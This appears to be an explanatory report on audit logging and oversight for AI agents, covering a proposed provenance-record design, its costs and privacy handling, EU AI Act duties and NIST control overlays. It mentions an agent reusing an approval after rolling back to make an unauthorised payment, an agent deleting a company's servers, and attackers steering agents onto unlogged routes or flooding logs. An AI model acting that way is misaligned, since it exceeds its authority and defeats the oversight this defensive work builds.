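Shah and Kathrotia, of Google, argue that a log of tool calls misses many causes of an agent's mistakes. Their November 2026 design also records what the agent reads, what a summary drops, what goes into long-term memory and what one agent passes to another. Each record identifies its inputs and outputs, so an investigator can trace a bad payment back to the text that led to it.

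They compared three kinds of log on 240 simulated runs, half of them with planted faults:

| Log | Faults detected | False alarms on normal runs | Responsible step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry, a common tracing standard | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Shah and Kathrotia's full records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The links between inputs and outputs mattered most. Without them, the share of faults traced to the right step fell to 48.3%.

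In one type of fault, an agent used an approval, returned to an earlier state and used the approval again. A log of tool calls would contain two payments that both looked approved. Shah and Kathrotia's records count how many times the agent has used each approval, so they reveal that the second payment was unauthorised.

The test favours their design because they planted the kinds of fault that their records are meant to reveal. They acknowledge that the design needs testing with live models and production systems. Their design also doesn't prevent an attacker from steering the agent towards a route that nobody logs, or from flooding the log with events.

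### The cost of full logging

The basic records are small, averaging 524 bytes in Shah and Kathrotia's test, and most types took less than 25 microseconds to write. A shop handling 1,000 refunds a day, with 20 records each, would produce about 10.5 megabytes a day, or 3.8 gigabytes a year. An operation with a million runs a day and a thousand records in each would produce about half a terabyte a day.

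Those figures exclude the full text of conversations and documents, which the records only point to. They also exclude screenshots, which matter for agents that work through a web browser. A thousand screenshots can take up hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes, and the company can't rely on retaking them later because the page may have changed.

A full log of exact arguments may also copy passwords that customers have pasted into support cases. A company can replace a sensitive value with its hash, but someone could still guess a predictable value, such as an account number. Shah and Kathrotia suggest a keyed hash, which requires a secret key to compute. For text that a reviewer must be able to read, they suggest encrypted or access-controlled storage.

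Customers may have a right to have their personal data deleted, but removing an entry from the hash chain would break every later link. *aiAuthZ* (2026) avoids this by hashing a digest of each entry's contents together with the decision, and storing the encrypted contents separately. After the retention period, the software clears the encrypted contents and adds a record of the deletion. The chain still passes its checks because it doesn't depend on the encrypted copy.

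This may not remove all the personal data. The entry may still contain a customer number or an approver's name, and the remaining digest could reveal a predictable value. A company would need to keep names and customer numbers out of the permanent part of the record, or replace them with codes whose key it can destroy.

### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs and human oversight for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. It divides these duties between providers, which develop a system and supply it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work.

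| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

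Six months is a fairly short minimum for keeping logs. The intruders first got into Salesloft's development platform between five and six months before Google described the theft of Drift's tokens, so a company that deleted its logs at six months would have had very little time to examine the earliest ones.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes that the logs must serve, which are to identify risks and major modifications, to help the provider monitor the system after sale, and to help the deployer monitor its operation. For most systems, Article 12 does not prescribe individual fields such as the approver or the policy version. It lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance notes, wrongly presents that list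 as a minimum for every high-risk system.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require a hash chain, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out. A provider could therefore comply with a log that its own administrators can edit.

Article 14 is similarly flexible about approval. It requires effective oversight, but in most cases a person doesn't have to approve each action. The rules for remote biometric identification are again stricter, because two people must usually verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Citibank's procedure would not have met that standard because the checker told the approver what to expect.

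None of these four articles applies to high-risk systems yet. An amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

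### Why many automated writes fall outside the Act

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its intended purpose, not by how much it can alter other systems. The areas listed in Annex III include employment, education, access to essential services and law enforcement. A program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if it never writes to another system, while an agent that can delete all of a company's servers may not be.

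| Automated write | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund a dishwasher | No | Annex III doesn't list refunds |
| Correct a phone number in a CRM | No | The change decides nothing about the customer |
| Delete a cloud test environment | No | It is not a safety function of critical infrastructure |
| Raise a consumer's credit limit after assessing their creditworthiness | Yes | Annex III covers credit assessment of individuals |
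| Raise a company's credit limit | No | The customer is not an individual |
| Decide an employee's promotion | Yes | Annex III covers decisions about working relationships |
| Enter a promotion that a manager has decided | No | The agent performs a narrow clerical task |

The two promotion examples use the same database field, so a company that lets its clerical agent start recommending promotions could move the agent into the high-risk category without changing its permissions. AI used in cloud systems can also be high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, but routine server maintenance usually won't meet that test.

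The Act's high-risk duties would not have covered PocketOS's agent, although the deletion disrupted car rental firms for a weekend. Other laws on data protection, accounting and payments may still require records of such changes. In the United States, the OCC (2026), which regulates national banks, has a framework for bank examiners that explicitly covers AI in payments and has sections on human involvement and auditability. The framework would apply to a bank's payment agent but not to the shop's.

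### NIST's plans for single-agent and multi-agent systems

NIST, the US standards agency, maintains a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. An overlay adapts those controls to a particular technology, and NIST is writing several for AI. NIST does not require organisations to use the overlays.

A September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The renaming did not alter the earlier documents.

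NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a single-agent system as one that makes decisions and acts with limited human supervision. The multi-agent description adds several agents that work together and coordinate their actions. NIST has not yet proposed a set of controls for either:

| Document | Status by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| SP 800-53 control catalogue | Final |
| Concept paper for the AI overlays, August 2025 | Issued for comment |
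| Outline of the overlay for predictive AI, January 2026 | Discussion draft |
| IR 8605D, the overlay for single-agent and multi-agent systems | Planned |
| Concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation, February 2026 | Request for input |
| Incident practices with the NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Published, voluntary |

The January outline, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), includes least privilege and proposes adding event logging and log review. But it concerns systems that make predictions, such as one that forecasts when a machine will fail. NIST planned to publish full drafts of the overview and the predictive-AI overlay by June 2026, but its project page still listed neither on 20 October. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

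The February paper, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), consists mainly of questions for companies about how they use agents and what worries them. The October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is more definite and includes collecting and retaining evidence among its ten practices, but it is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

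Companies can already apply the final catalogue to their agents. The table below infers how four of its controls would differ for a refund, since NIST has not drawn the comparison itself:

| Control | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | A credential limited to this refund | A separate credential for each agent, with payment rights for only one |
| Separation of duties (AC-5) | A supervisor approves the agent's request | A supervisor still approves it, because a second agent may share the first one's errors or credentials |
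| Content of audit records (AU-3) | The agent, action, time and result | The same, plus which agent delegated the task and what it passed on |
| Review of audit records (AU-6) | Compare the agent's log with the provider's | Join all the agents' logs through a shared identifier first |

The January outline assumes that an organisation already follows the catalogue's moderate baseline, a standard set of controls for systems where a failure would cause serious but not severe harm. That baseline requires logs to be protected from unauthorised changes, but only the high baseline requires cryptographic protection. A company could therefore meet the moderate baseline without a hash chain, and would have to decide whether its agents' payments or deletions justify one.
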